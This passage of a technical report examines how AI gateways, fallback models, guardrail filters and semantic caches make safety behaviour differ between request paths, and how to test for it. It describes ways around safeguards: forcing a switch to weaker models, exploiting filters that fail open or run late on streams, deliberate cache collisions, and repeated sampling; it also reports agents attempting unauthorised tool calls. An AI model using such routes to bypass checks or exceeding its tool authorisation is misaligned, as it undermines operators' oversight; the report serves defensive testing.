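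Callers can also influence the path, since LiteLLM lets them name their own fallback models in a request. Until version 1.85.0, the gateway also appears to have accepted test flags that simulated a failure, including a content-policy block, so a caller could have triggered a switch to a fallback model at will. It now removes these flags from incoming requests. The access check limits callers to fallback models that their key allows.

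A switch between providers can also remove the first model's reasoning from earlier turns. Providers encrypt this reasoning, and a substitute from another company can't decrypt it. LiteLLM keeps a readable summary of it for requests in one of OpenAI's formats but drops Claude's thinking blocks. If the first model had concluded earlier that a user's story seemed implausible, the substitute would have to work this out again from the visible conversation.

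Operators can look for these switches later in LiteLLM's log, which records the model group the caller requested, the group that answered and the number of fallbacks. But a group can contain different models. In one of LiteLLM's examples, the group "chat" contains GPT-6 Luna, with GPT-6.1 Sol as its backup. The group names in the log would not show a switch between them, because both models are in the same group. The gateway identifies the exact deployment in a separate field of the response.

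### What a switch between providers can change

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI compared how well four frontier models resist jailbreaks under the same conditions. Its toolkit automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts on high-risk subjects, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

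FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It estimated how much an attacker using the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
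| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is about 240 times the $58 figure, and the real difference may be larger because $14,000 is a lower bound. Some of the successful jailbreaks against the weaker models used techniques that anyone could find on public forums within about fifteen minutes.

If an attacker can make a gateway switch from Fable 5 to Grok 4.5, the cost of breaking the product falls from more than $14,000 to about $58, plus the cost of causing the switch. A strong filter covering the whole gateway would raise the cost of breaking the product again.

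A badly configured fallback matters more for people who would never look for another provider, such as an employee who wants a threatening letter or pupils using a school's assistant. It adds little for a determined attacker with an account elsewhere, who could skip the gateway and go straight to Grok. The company that runs the product is also responsible for what it produces, whichever provider's model wrote it.

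These costs describe the effort needed to find a reusable jailbreak, not how often a model fails. All four models might refuse the same harmful request if it were asked in plain words. The costs also depend on FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and it reports that an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The result applies to July 2026, and a provider can strengthen or loosen the safeguards around a model without changing the model's name. FAR.AI considers the gap fixable because other developers already use defences against every type of attack that succeeded.

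### Filters that silently did not run

A filter may also fail to run even though the operator has configured it correctly. LiteLLM fixed several defects of this kind in 2026.

The first defect involved filters that are attached to a single model and check its answer. According to the title of pull request 23774 (a proposed code change), these filters did not run on non-streaming calls, which return the complete answer at once. Such calls should be easier to filter than streaming ones, since the whole answer is available before anyone sees it. The fix appears in the list of changes for LiteLLM 1.83.3, but it is unclear how long the defect existed. The release that introduced model-level filters included an example filter that also ran after the model answered, so anyone who copied it and made non-streaming calls could have been affected.

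Another defect seems to have affected filters that run before the model receives the request. The title of pull request 29654, *fix(proxy): merge model-level guardrails before pre_call_hook*, suggests that the gateway added a model's filters to the request only after the input filters had run. If so, a filter meant to remove personal data would have had no effect. CodSpeed, a site that measures how code changes affect speed, lists the change as merging into a staging branch, where the project collects changes before a release.

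LiteLLM's *v1.88.3* fixed the opposite problem, in which model-level filters ran more than once before the call. The filters were evidently running by then, although 29654 isn't in the release notes. Running a filter twice mostly wastes time and money, but if the filter is a language model whose verdict can vary on the same input, the second run also adds another chance of a false alarm.

The third defect depended on the endpoint. OpenAI's models accept requests in an older format called Chat Completions and a newer one called Responses, which divides the text into different kinds of parts. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* updated the code shared by several filters, including those from Lakera, IBM and Microsoft's Azure, to find text in the newer format, and describes this as restoring coverage. Before the fix, a filter that was switched on could miss text in a Responses request that it would have checked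 in a Chat Completions request to the same model.

These examples show that a correct configuration is weak evidence that a filter runs, though they don't show that anyone received dangerous help as a result. Users complain when a filter blocks too much, but they may not notice when it doesn't run, because the answers look normal. LiteLLM's defects are visible because the project publishes its changes. Similar mistakes in a private gateway might never become known outside the company.

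### The same model on different platforms and accounts

Providers don't always update every platform at once. Anthropic's improved biology classifier reached the Claude apps and Anthropic's developer platform on 6 August 2026. Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry were to follow. Anthropic's help page, which includes information from September, still listed these four as waiting, but that line may be out of date.

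During such a delay, someone could ask Fable 5 about a lab result in the Claude app and get an answer, while the old classifier blocked the same question in a clinic's program running on Bedrock. The clinic's user could get an answer from a substitute model only if the developer had set up fallback. The older classifier was stricter, so the delay mainly caused over-refusal. If a company were instead closing a loophole, the platforms that had to wait would stay open to attack for longer.

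Safety checks can also depend on the customer's account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes safeguards for models in its developer interface that it rates High or Critical in cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. These safeguards differ from those in Codex. For most organisations, OpenAI looks for signs of suspicious activity and temporarily withdraws access to the model once those signs pass a threshold.

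Some organisations have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their requests and answers. OpenAI can suspend these organisations too, but it also checks their individual requests and may block one immediately, probably because it can't later review text it hasn't kept. The same suspicious request could therefore produce an error for a customer with zero data retention and an answer for a customer without it, who would lose access only if the suspicious requests continued. This difference is intended, but a tester who compared single requests from two accounts could mistake it for a defect.

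A suspension can also affect people who did nothing wrong. Developers can send OpenAI a separate identifier for each of their users, and OpenAI may then suspend only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. If that organisation's gateway switches to a backup model when a suspension causes errors, one person's hacking requests could move all of its users to that model.

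An approval under Trusted Access, OpenAI's program for verified security researchers, covers only a particular person or service using a particular model in a particular project and product. The same researcher may get an answer in one tool and a refusal in another. OpenAI adds that using a model's name doesn't by itself grant access, and that a general name can refer to different models depending on what the customer is approved to use.

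### When a filter breaks

Many filters call another model or another company's service, which can time out, return an error or send a reply that the gateway can't read. When that happens, a filter that fails open lets the request through unchecked, while one that fails closed stops it.

Databricks' filters fail closed. The gateway attempts a check up to twice, for 15 seconds each time, and blocks the request if neither attempt succeeds. The filter model can have its own backup, which reduces the number of blocked requests but means that different models may check similar requests on different days. If the owner of a custom filter endpoint loses access to the model behind it, every check fails and the gateway blocks every request the filter covers, which can disable a whole product.

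Databricks also has a test mode, called "Log", in which the filter records its results without acting on them. A filter in this mode effectively fails open, so if it breaks, the request goes through and the user isn't notified. If an operator forgets to switch from testing to enforcement, requests that fail the filter's check will still go through, even though the filter appears in the list.

In version 1.83.3, LiteLLM added the option to record a filter's failure and continue with the request. It recommends this for less critical filters, where keeping the service available matters more than enforcing the rule.

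A simple calculation shows why operators might choose to fail open. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests, a filter catches 90% of those answers, and the filter is broken 1% of the time. If it fails open, the overall failure rate is

10% × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01) = 1.09%.

If the filter fails closed, the failure rate is 0.99%. This is only 0.1 percentage points lower than if it fails open, and it blocks an extra 100 of every 10,000 harmless requests. But the average failure rate for a filter that fails open is again much lower than the worst case, which is 10% during an outage. Someone who can cause or detect an outage can exploit it.

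Operators also have to decide what happens when a working filter flags a request. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* lets them arrange filters in a sequence. In LiteLLM's example, a fast filter runs first, and a request that passes it goes straight to the model. If the fast filter flags the request, a stricter filter checks it, and the gateway blocks it only if that filter flags it too.

Suppose each filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. This sequence, which blocks a request only if both filters flag it, would block 81% of harmful requests (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.25% of harmless ones. LiteLLM's simpler policy runs all filters at once and blocks a request if any of them flags it. It would block 99% of harmful requests, but also 9.75% of harmless ones. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the difference would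 be smaller in practice. But adding a strict filter to recheck what the fast filter flags makes the system more permissive than the fast filter alone, which an operator may not expect.

The software version can also change what happens when a filter fails. Fiddler, which provides a filter for LiteLLM, warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the "fail_on_error" setting but ignore it, so two companies with identical settings can handle a broken filter differently. Versions before 1.87.0 also reported blocked requests as server errors (500) instead of bad requests (400). Many programs treat a server error as an outage and retry, so they could send a blocked request again, possibly to another model.

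### When the check finishes too late

Many assistants stream their answers, showing each part as the model writes it. An output filter that needs the complete answer then finishes only after the user has seen it. A filter can instead check the text in batches, but the user still sees some of it first. If the filter checks every k tokens, the model writes v tokens a second and each check takes c seconds, the amount of forbidden text that the user can see before the filter stops the answer is at most about

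k + v × c.

If output is streamed at 60 tokens a second and checked in batches of 100 tokens, and each check takes half a second, a user can see 130 tokens, or roughly 100 words, before a check stops the response. That can be enough for a threatening message to do most of its harm, while a long technical answer may still be in its introduction.

The product can instead hold back each batch until the check is finished. In this example, the first words would appear after about 2.2 seconds. Smaller batches reduce the delay, but a filter that checks only the newest batch then has less context for detecting dangerous text. A non-streaming call lets the filter check the whole answer before the user sees any of it, but the user would wait more than ten seconds for a 600-token answer.

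When a filter stops a streamed answer, the developer's program has to deal with the text already on the screen. Anthropic sends its refusal signal at the end of the partial answer, and OpenAI may return its cybersecurity error mid-stream for customers with zero data retention. A program that ignores these signals may display the fragment as if it were complete. A fallback may not solve this, and LiteLLM warns developers not to assume that one can cleanly restart an answer their program has already partly used.

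## Serving stored answers

A stored answer passed the guardrails that applied when a model wrote it, but those guardrails may be out of date or wrong for the person asking now. A cache can therefore create a safety gap even in a product with only one model and no fallback.

### Three things called caching

An exact response cache reuses an answer only when a new request matches an earlier one word for word. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?". Both have the same answer, but a system with an exact cache would run the model twice.

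A semantic cache compares the meaning of requests, so it could answer the second question with the stored answer to the first. It finds more matches than an exact cache, but it can treat two different questions as the same.

A prompt cache stores only the model's intermediate calculations for the opening part of a text, such as a long system prompt, and reuses them when another request begins the same way. The model still writes a new answer, so its safety training applies and the output filters have new text to check. If the operator changes the system prompt, the stored calculations can't be reused from the point of the change onward. Prompt caches therefore avoid the gaps described below, although they can affect privacy. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that differences in response time can reveal what other customers have asked.

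Semantic caches suit short, self-contained requests such as search queries. Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba all offer tools or instructions for building them.

### How a semantic cache finds an answer

A typical semantic cache handles a request in five steps.

1. A small embedding model turns the request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The two embedding models in Liang and colleagues' tests produce 384 and 1,024 numbers.
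2. The cache looks for the stored request with the closest vector.
3. It calculates how similar the two vectors are.
4. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the cache returns the stored answer.
5. If not, the model writes an answer, and the cache stores it with the new vector. A full cache has to delete an older entry first.

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For vectors a and b, the cache returns the stored answer if

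(a · b) / (|a| |b|) ≥ t,

where t is the threshold. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. Some caches set a maximum distance instead, as in *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026), but the principle is the same.

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) gives similarity scores for some real search queries. "Does cbd show on drug tests" scored 0.975 against a stored query that differed by only a few letters and words. "Best workout plan for weight loss" scored 0.890 against "best workout routine to lose weight". With a threshold of 0.97, the cache would reuse the stored answer about drug tests but run the model for the workout plan, even though the stored workout answer would have been adequate.

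### Where stored answers go wrong

**A cache can serve answers that predate a policy change.** Suppose a company decides on Monday that its assistant should stop writing plans for long fasts, but the cache already holds one that the assistant wrote on Sunday. Someone who asks on Tuesday can still get that plan, although the model would now decline to write it. The same thing can happen when the company replaces the model, because better safety training doesn't change answers already in the cache.

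If the product receives one million requests a day and answers 30% of them from its cache, up to 300,000 answers on the first day after the change may follow the old policy. A 30% rate is plausible, since *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which about a third of web searches and chatbot requests repeated or resembled others. The 300,000 is an upper limit because the cache also collects new answers during the day and most stored answers have nothing to do with the change. If the change affects one in a thousand of them, about 300 people get an answer that the company no longer allows.

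A cache can give one user an answer meant for another. Suppose a verified security researcher asks about a software vulnerability and gets a detailed answer, and the next day an unverified user asks nearly the same question. If the cache compares only the text of the questions, it returns the researcher's answer. A 15-year-old could get an answer written for an adult in the same way. Age restrictions that depend on telling the model the user's age category have no effect here, because the model doesn't run when the answer comes from the cache. A cached answer that draws on one user's files or saved memories could also reveal private information to another user.

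**A check that runs only when the model runs misses requests answered from the cache.** A company adds an output filter for threats between the model and the cache. The filter checks every new answer, but not the threatening letter that the cache stored last week. An input classifier placed after the cache has a similar gap, because a request that finds a stored answer never reaches it. If the cache is in a customer's gateway, the model provider doesn't see these requests, so they can't count towards the suspicious activity for which OpenAI suspends access.

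A **false hit** is a cached answer returned for a request that needed a different one. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take, and a parent later asks the same about a four-year-old. The questions share most of their words, so their vectors may be close enough for the cache to return the adult dose. The stored answer was correct and harmless for the first person, so an output filter that checks only the answer has no basis for blocking it. Follow-up questions such as "How much can she take?" are also risky because their meaning depends on the earlier conversation, which is lost if the cache matches only the latest message.

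A cache can return a refusal to someone whose question is harmless. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's phone, and the model refuses. The cache could later return that refusal to a person who has forgotten their own passcode and asks how to get into their phone. A cache may also store refusals by accident. Anthropic's classifier refusals arrive as successful responses, so a cache that stores every successful response would keep them, including answers that the classifier cut off halfway. A refusal stored before Anthropic improved its biology classifier in August 2026 could have kept blocking a question that the new classifier allows.

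Caching also changes the effect of random variation in a model's replies. Suppose a model answers a certain forbidden request 1% of the time. Without a cache, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the cache has stored an initial refusal, all 100 attempts get that refusal. But if the first reply was a forbidden answer, everyone who asks afterwards gets it too. Across many such requests, the average failure rate stays the same, but the failures are concentrated in a few answers that the cache returns repeatedly.

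### Why a looser threshold is cheaper and less reliable

Lowering the threshold lets the cache reuse more answers, which saves money because the model runs less often. But the cache also matches questions that are less alike. Cui and colleagues measured both effects with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on several collections of requests. The error column gives the share of all requests that received a wrong cached answer in the worst run.

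| Threshold | Chat prompts answered from the cache | Search queries answered from the cache | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 32.3% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.98 | 51.5% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.97 | 65.6% | 23.2% | 5.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.97 doubled both the share of chat prompts answered from the cache and the highest error rate. Even 0.99, the strictest setting, was fairly unreliable. At that setting, no collection had more than about 32% of its requests answered from the cache, so at least 8% of the cached answers in the worst run were wrong.

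No single similarity threshold separates correct matches from incorrect ones. In a test with 45,000 classification requests, Schroeder and colleagues found that the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily, and that the best threshold differed widely between stored requests. Baral and colleagues tested nine embedding models on 74,265 pairs of sentences, 45% of which meant the same thing. Averaged over all possible hit rates, the best model's matches were correct 44.5% of the time, compared with about 81% for a perfect model. This average includes hit rates so high that even a perfect model would return some wrong answers, so a real cache should do better.

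Schroeder and colleagues' system, vCache, learns a separate rule for each stored answer. Let p be the estimated probability that the answer is right for the new request, and δ the error rate that the operator will accept. If p is below 1 − δ, vCache runs the model with a probability of at least

τ = (1 − δ − p) / (1 − p).

With δ at 1% and p at 95%, τ is 80%. The cache returns the stored answer in the other 20% of cases, and 5% of those answers are wrong, so the overall error rate is 1%. Once p reaches 99%, the cache can return the stored answer every time. vCache has to estimate p from a limited number of earlier comparisons, so it uses a cautious value.

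This caution reduces the savings. With δ at 1%, vCache answered 16.4% of Cui and colleagues' chat prompts from the cache and 3.5% of their search queries. Their system, Surplus, combines the evidence from reworded versions of a question and applies the error limit to all requests together. It answered 25.5% of the chat prompts and 6.9% of the search queries from the cache. Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 main tests, while vCache exceeded it in one. In a separate test under heavy load, Surplus cut the average waiting time by 32% and vCache by 24%.

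A threshold that works now may fail when people start asking about other things. Cui and colleagues also tested a method that sets its threshold using the first tenth of the requests and then keeps it fixed. When the subject of the requests changed over time, the method answered 11% to 13% of them incorrectly, against a target of 1%.

An error limit counts a wrong dose the same as a poor film recommendation. At one million requests a day, a 1% limit allows 10,000 wrong answers, which could be concentrated in medical questions. These systems also count a stored answer as correct if it matches what the model would write now, even if the model is wrong. In one test of a vCache-style cache, *Many Steps into One* (2026) found that 62% to 92% of the cached answers were wrong when compared with verified ones, mainly because the model was often wrong. A stored answer that gives forbidden advice also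 counts as correct if the model would give the same advice now.

### Deliberate collisions and LaCache

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can deliberately cause false hits. Attempts to replace the answers that other users receive had an 86% hit rate.

LaCache, Liang and colleagues' defence, compares the questions and also the beginnings of their answers. An attacker can choose the wording of a request fairly freely but has less control over the model's response. When the cache finds a matching question, a small draft model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer. LaCache compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer and returns the stored answer only if the two are similar enough. Otherwise, the main model answers the question, and it can keep the draft tokens that are consistent with its own predictions.

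Liang and colleagues tested LaCache with two language models and two embedding models. They used 500 samples for each attack and 500 pairs of harmless questions, each pairing a real search question with a reworded version. In the main setup, they compared four attacks and counted only the attempts in which the model had produced the harmful response the attacker wanted. Without a defence, the cache would have passed that response on to the victim in 80% to 97% of cases, depending on the attack. LaCache reduced this to 0% to 4% for three attacks and 14% for the fourth. The cache still reused answers for 93% of the harmless pairs, down from 100%.

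Another defence used a language model to look for suspicious requests and kept 99% of the harmless matches. It stopped nearly all attempts at one attack but let through 44% to 87% of attempts at the others.

LaCache's check took 108.5 milliseconds per request when the main model wrote the first tokens, 68.6 with a draft model and 50 with an even smaller one. Liang and colleagues estimate that a cache with this check keeps 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an unprotected cache. A product that answers 30% of its requests from the cache would answer 27.9% if it lost the same 7% of harmless matches.

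An attacker who knew how LaCache worked could still succeed in 15% to 17% of attempts with the most effective method tested. These attacks were less convincing because in 29 of 34 successful cases, the victim would have seen the genuine answer before the harmful text, which often contradicted it.

A more serious weakness for ordinary users is that a wrong answer can begin much like the right one. Liang and colleagues give two examples, an answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia and another that gives the boiling point of water as 80 degrees Celsius. These scored 0.824 and 0.827 for similarity to the correct answers, above the 0.70 threshold for that combination of models, so LaCache would apparently have returned both. The paracetamol answers for an adult and a child might also differ mainly in their numbers, which LaCache could miss.

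### Remedies and what they cost

**More information in the key.** A cache looks up answers by key. If the key contains only the question, a teenager can get an answer meant for an adult, or a user can get one written under last month's rules. The operator can add the policy version, class of user, language and model to the key and require each to match exactly. User classes can be broad, such as under 18, adult, and verified for security work. Language matters because some embedding models place translations close together, so a cache might return an answer in the wrong language or with another country's emergency number.

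The cache key should identify the model that produced the answer, not the one the user requested. Otherwise, if a weaker backup model answers requests during a ten-minute overload, the cache may keep returning those answers for days under the main model's name.

A more detailed key lowers the hit rate because each group of users has to fill its own part of the cache. If people ask a question N times before the stored answer expires, the model runs once and the hit rate for that question is 1 − 1/N. If the key divides these people into k groups, the model has to run once for each group, and the hit rate is

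1 − k/N.

Splitting the cache by two user classes, two languages and two models creates eight groups. This lowers the hit rate from 95% to 60% for a question that people ask 20 times, but only from 99.9% to 99.2% for one they ask 1,000 times. Splitting by policy version has almost no effect on the hit rate until the version changes, when the cache starts again from empty.

Storing a separate answer for each group also takes up space. Cui and colleagues' system answered 24.9% of classification requests from the cache when the cache was limited to half the number of requests in the test, and 20.0% when it was limited to a tenth.

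The product can run its current filters on both the new request and the stored answer before returning anything. If the filters wrongly block 5% of harmless answers, a cache hit rate of 30% falls to 28.5%. The check also makes the user wait. To reduce this delay, the operator can record which version of the filter approved each answer and check the answer again only when the filter changes. This works for a filter that detects threats, but a rule that depends on who is asking has to be checked every time.

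Checking whether two questions really match is harder. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) warns that having a language model judge each match before the user gets an answer would remove much of the speed advantage. Its system, Krites, runs the judge in the background, so only later users benefit from an approved match. Baral and colleagues tried ten smaller models as a second check. The models added only 17 to 66 milliseconds, but all ten made the cache less accurate overall when combined with the best embedding model.

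A simple rule can catch some false hits. FreshCache, a cache for answers based on web searches, rejects a match if one question names a person, place or product that the other doesn't. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon tested this rule on 20 misleading pairs, such as questions about the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 16 Pro, and it blocked 15 of them (*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, 2026). The rule probably wouldn't help with the paracetamol question, because "adult" and "child" aren't names.

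**Expiry and purging.** An expiry time limits how long an outdated answer can stay in the cache. The table uses the earlier example of a product with one million requests a day and a 30% hit rate, and assumes that nobody clears the cache after the policy change. It also shows how expiry affects a question that people ask ten times a day on average.

| Expiry time | Answers from before the change, first day | Answers from before the change, in total | Hit rate for the example question |
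|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6,250 | 6,250 | 29% |
| 1 day | 150,000 | 150,000 | 91% |
| 7 days | about 279,000 | 1,050,000 | 99% |

The hit rates come from the formula λT / (1 + λT), where λ is how many times a day people ask the question and T is the expiry time in days. The counts use a fixed overall hit rate of 30%, although a very short expiry time would lower the actual rate. The counts also apply only if the expiry period starts when the cache stores an answer. If every reuse restarts that period, a popular answer may never expire.

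The right expiry time depends on the subject. FreshCache estimates how quickly web pages change and reuses a stored answer only while the estimated risk that it is out of date is at most 10%. Mansoor and colleagues' estimates allow reuse for about 1.6 days for slowly changing facts, 1.5 hours for news and finance, and 18 minutes for live prices and scores. One day after the researchers filled the caches, the pages behind 3.3% of FreshCache's reused results had changed, compared with 14.9% for a cache with fixed expiry times. A language model classified about a third of such changes as affecting the answer.

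A policy change can make many cached answers outdated at once, and the operator knows when it happens, so the operator can purge the cache, deleting the affected answers immediately. Deleting everything is safest, but the hit rate drops to zero and recovers only as the cache refills. Deleting only the answers on the affected subject preserves more of the savings, but the operator may miss some.

*Many Steps into One* shows that the trade-off between fresh answers and savings can be large. A cache that stored only verified answers, reused them only for exact repeats and deleted them when notified of a change gave almost no outdated answers, but it could answer only 13% of requests in a single step. A semantic cache without vCache's safety margin answered about 85% of requests from storage, but between 1% and 5.36% of answers were out of date.

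The operator can choose not to store answers about subjects such as self-harm, medicine doses or weapons. If these make up 5% of the cached answers that users receive, a 30% hit rate falls to 28.5%. The operator needs a classifier to recognise these subjects, and a single answer that it misses can reach many people. Running the classifier again when someone requests a stored answer may catch one it missed earlier, particularly if the operator has improved the classifier since.

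Leaving out personalised answers can lower the hit rate much more. The product would have to skip the cache whenever an answer depends on a user's files, memories or earlier messages, which in a chat may include almost everything after the first message. If conversations average five messages and cache hits are spread evenly among them, caching only answers to the first message cuts the hit rate from 30% to 6%. In practice the loss is probably smaller, because later messages are less likely to match anything in the cache.

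Refusals usually make up a small share of answers, so leaving them out of the cache has little effect on the hit rate. But someone who keeps sending the same harmful request then gets a new chance at an answer each time. An operator can prevent much of this by storing refusals and reusing them only for exact repeats. This also prevents a refusal about a neighbour's phone from blocking a question about the user's own.

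## Testing whether safety behaviour is the same on every path

A test prompt sent to an AI product usually takes the most common path, so it reveals little about the backup model, the cache or an endpoint that few people use. To find differences between paths, a company has to send the same requests down each one and compare the answers.

### Forcing each path

The basic experiment has five steps.

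1. List the paths that a request can take. A product with two main models, one backup, two endpoints and a cache that may be empty or full has up to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.
2. Force each path. Engineers can fix the served model, make the gateway treat a provider as unavailable, or give a test account a usage limit of zero.
3. Send the same harmful and harmless prompts down all of them. Some of the harmless prompts should look risky, because those are the ones most likely to reveal over-refusal.
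4. Repeat each prompt in a new conversation, with the paths in random order. If the tester finishes one path before starting the next, a model update in between can look like a difference between paths.
5. Grade the answers without knowing which path produced them.

The tester also has to decide beforehand what the policy allows on each path, so that an intended difference, such as stricter rules for teenagers, doesn't count as a failure. The tester should use the log to confirm that every request took the intended path and that the intended checks ran on it, since LiteLLM's defects showed that a correctly configured filter may not run.

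Blind grading requires the tester to remove any notice that the model changed, which an answer may contain. The choice of grader can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times each. A search for standard refusal phrases counted every request as answered at least once. Manual inspection put the share at about 42%, because some of the responses counted as answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Grading by phrase search could therefore make a small model look more dangerous than a large one just because the small model produces more incoherent text.

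Forced tests measure each path's failure rate, f_r, but not its share of risky requests, p_r. To estimate the shares, the tester can send the harmful prompts through the product again without forcing a path and count how many take each one. A backup model that receives only requests blocked by the main model's checks also needs a test on such requests, because its failure rate on an ordinary mix of requests could be much lower.

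Some gaps appear only in particular circumstances, which the tester has to create.

| Situation | How to create it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Switch during a conversation | Change the model after a set number of messages | Whether the answers differ from those in conversations that stay on one model |
| Main model unavailable | Make its provider return errors | Whether the backup gets the same filters |
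| Filter unavailable | Make the filter time out | Whether the request goes through unchecked |
| Usage limit reached | Use up a test account's allowance | Whether the substitute refuses the same requests |
| Cold (empty) cache | Clear the cache before each prompt | What the model answers now |
| Warm (filled) cache | Ask a similar question first from another kind of account | Whether the second user gets an answer meant for the first |

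If the cache already holds a response, ten identical requests may return that same response ten times, which would not show how often the model fails. A similar problem can occur with Anthropic's fallback. Anthropic keeps a record for an hour of which model served a conversation, and that record covers the customer's whole organisation, so an identical test prompt sent within the hour might go straight to the substitute model. Sending requests without the fallback setting avoids this.

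For long conversations, a tester can adapt a design from *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026). A 25-turn conversation starts by giving the model an identity and a user preference, then moves to unrelated subjects. The user changes the preference midway, and the model has to recall the details at turns 10, 24 and 25. The researchers also track the identifier some providers return for the system that produced an answer, and the amount of text stored in the prompt cache, which drops when a new model takes over. Using these and other tests on ten commercial gateways, they found silent model substitutions and lost context.

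The design Lin and colleagues used would also suit safety testing, although that was not their purpose. The user could mention early on that they are 15, talk about other things and ask for a fasting plan after the switch. Comparing the result with conversations held entirely on each model would show whether the switch itself causes a problem. For example, the gateway may have dropped the message that mentioned the user's age. Otherwise, the new model may simply be less careful in general.

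Tests should also include agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) measured how often models attempted tool calls that they weren't authorised to make. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Falling back to a cheaper model could therefore matter more in an agent than in a chat, although the models weren't matched into pairs that a product would switch between.

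### What to measure

The main results are the failure rate of each path and the highest of those rates. The over-refusal rate is also needed, because a path that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero.

Two paths can have equal failure rates but fail on different prompts. If path A fails on 15 prompts and path B on 15 others, someone who can try both gets 30 forbidden answers instead of 15. The tester therefore also needs to measure how often the paths disagree on the same prompt, and subtract the disagreement expected by chance.

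To do this, run every prompt twice on each path. Let D_AB be the share of prompts on which one run of A and one run of B get different grades, and let D_AA and D_BB be the shares on which two runs of the same path differ. The excess disagreement is

E = D_AB − (D_AA + D_BB) / 2.

If paths A and B give different results on 9% of prompts, while repeated runs differ on 5% for A and 3% for B, the difference between paths exceeds the average difference within a path (4%) by 5 percentage points.

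If path A fails on a prompt with probability a and path B with probability b, the paths disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Path A disagrees with itself with probability 2a(1 − a), and B with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of these two self-disagreement rates from the disagreement between paths, as the formula does, leaves (a − b)². The excess is zero if both paths fail half the time at random, and 100% if one always fails where the other never does. It gives little weight to small differences in probability, so it complements the failure rates but can't replace them.

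### How much refusals vary between runs

Responses can vary even when a model always picks its most likely next word, a setting called greedy decoding or temperature 0. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs at this setting. The server processes requests in batches, and a different batch can change the order of additions inside the model, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. This occasionally changes one word, and the rest of the answer then diverges. The refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so overall rates changed little.

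Higher temperatures make a model's choice of words more random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, at four temperatures and with five random seeds at each. A language model labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full answers. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. With the temperature held constant, the average share was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

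These figures overstate how often a model switches between refusing and helping, because they count a change from a refusal to a partial answer as a switch. When Larsen grouped partial answers with refusals, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The grader also added noise. For Qwen 2.5, it gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 prompts for which all five responses were identical. Testers can avoid this by grading each distinct answer once.

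The subject of the prompt also made a large difference. By Larsen's measure, 89% of 112 prompts about copyright were unstable, compared with none of 15 about self-harm. A variation rate from a mixed set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to the most dangerous requests. These models are all small, and large commercial ones may vary less.

Repeated runs matter most for estimating what a persistent user can get. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents four times on each combination of task and software. An attack succeeded in 46.0% of combinations in a single run, and in 55.0% at least once in four runs. If the runs had been independent, with the same 46% chance for every combination, an attack would have succeeded at least once in more than 90% of combinations. Most successful attacks evidently came from the same combinations each time. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks,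 also found more vulnerable cases with each additional run for every model.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), by contrast, found that the overall rate of successful attacks was fairly stable across three runs of 60 cases. The number of successes varied by at most one in 27 of 30 categories, but this is limited evidence of stability because each category had only two cases on average.

The results are compatible because one answer per prompt is usually enough to estimate a path's average failure rate, provided there are many prompts, but identifying which prompts differ takes more answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, three answers 95.1% and ten answers 97.8%.

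### How many prompts a comparison needs

A clean result from a small test is weak evidence of safety. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
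| 3,000 | 0.1% |

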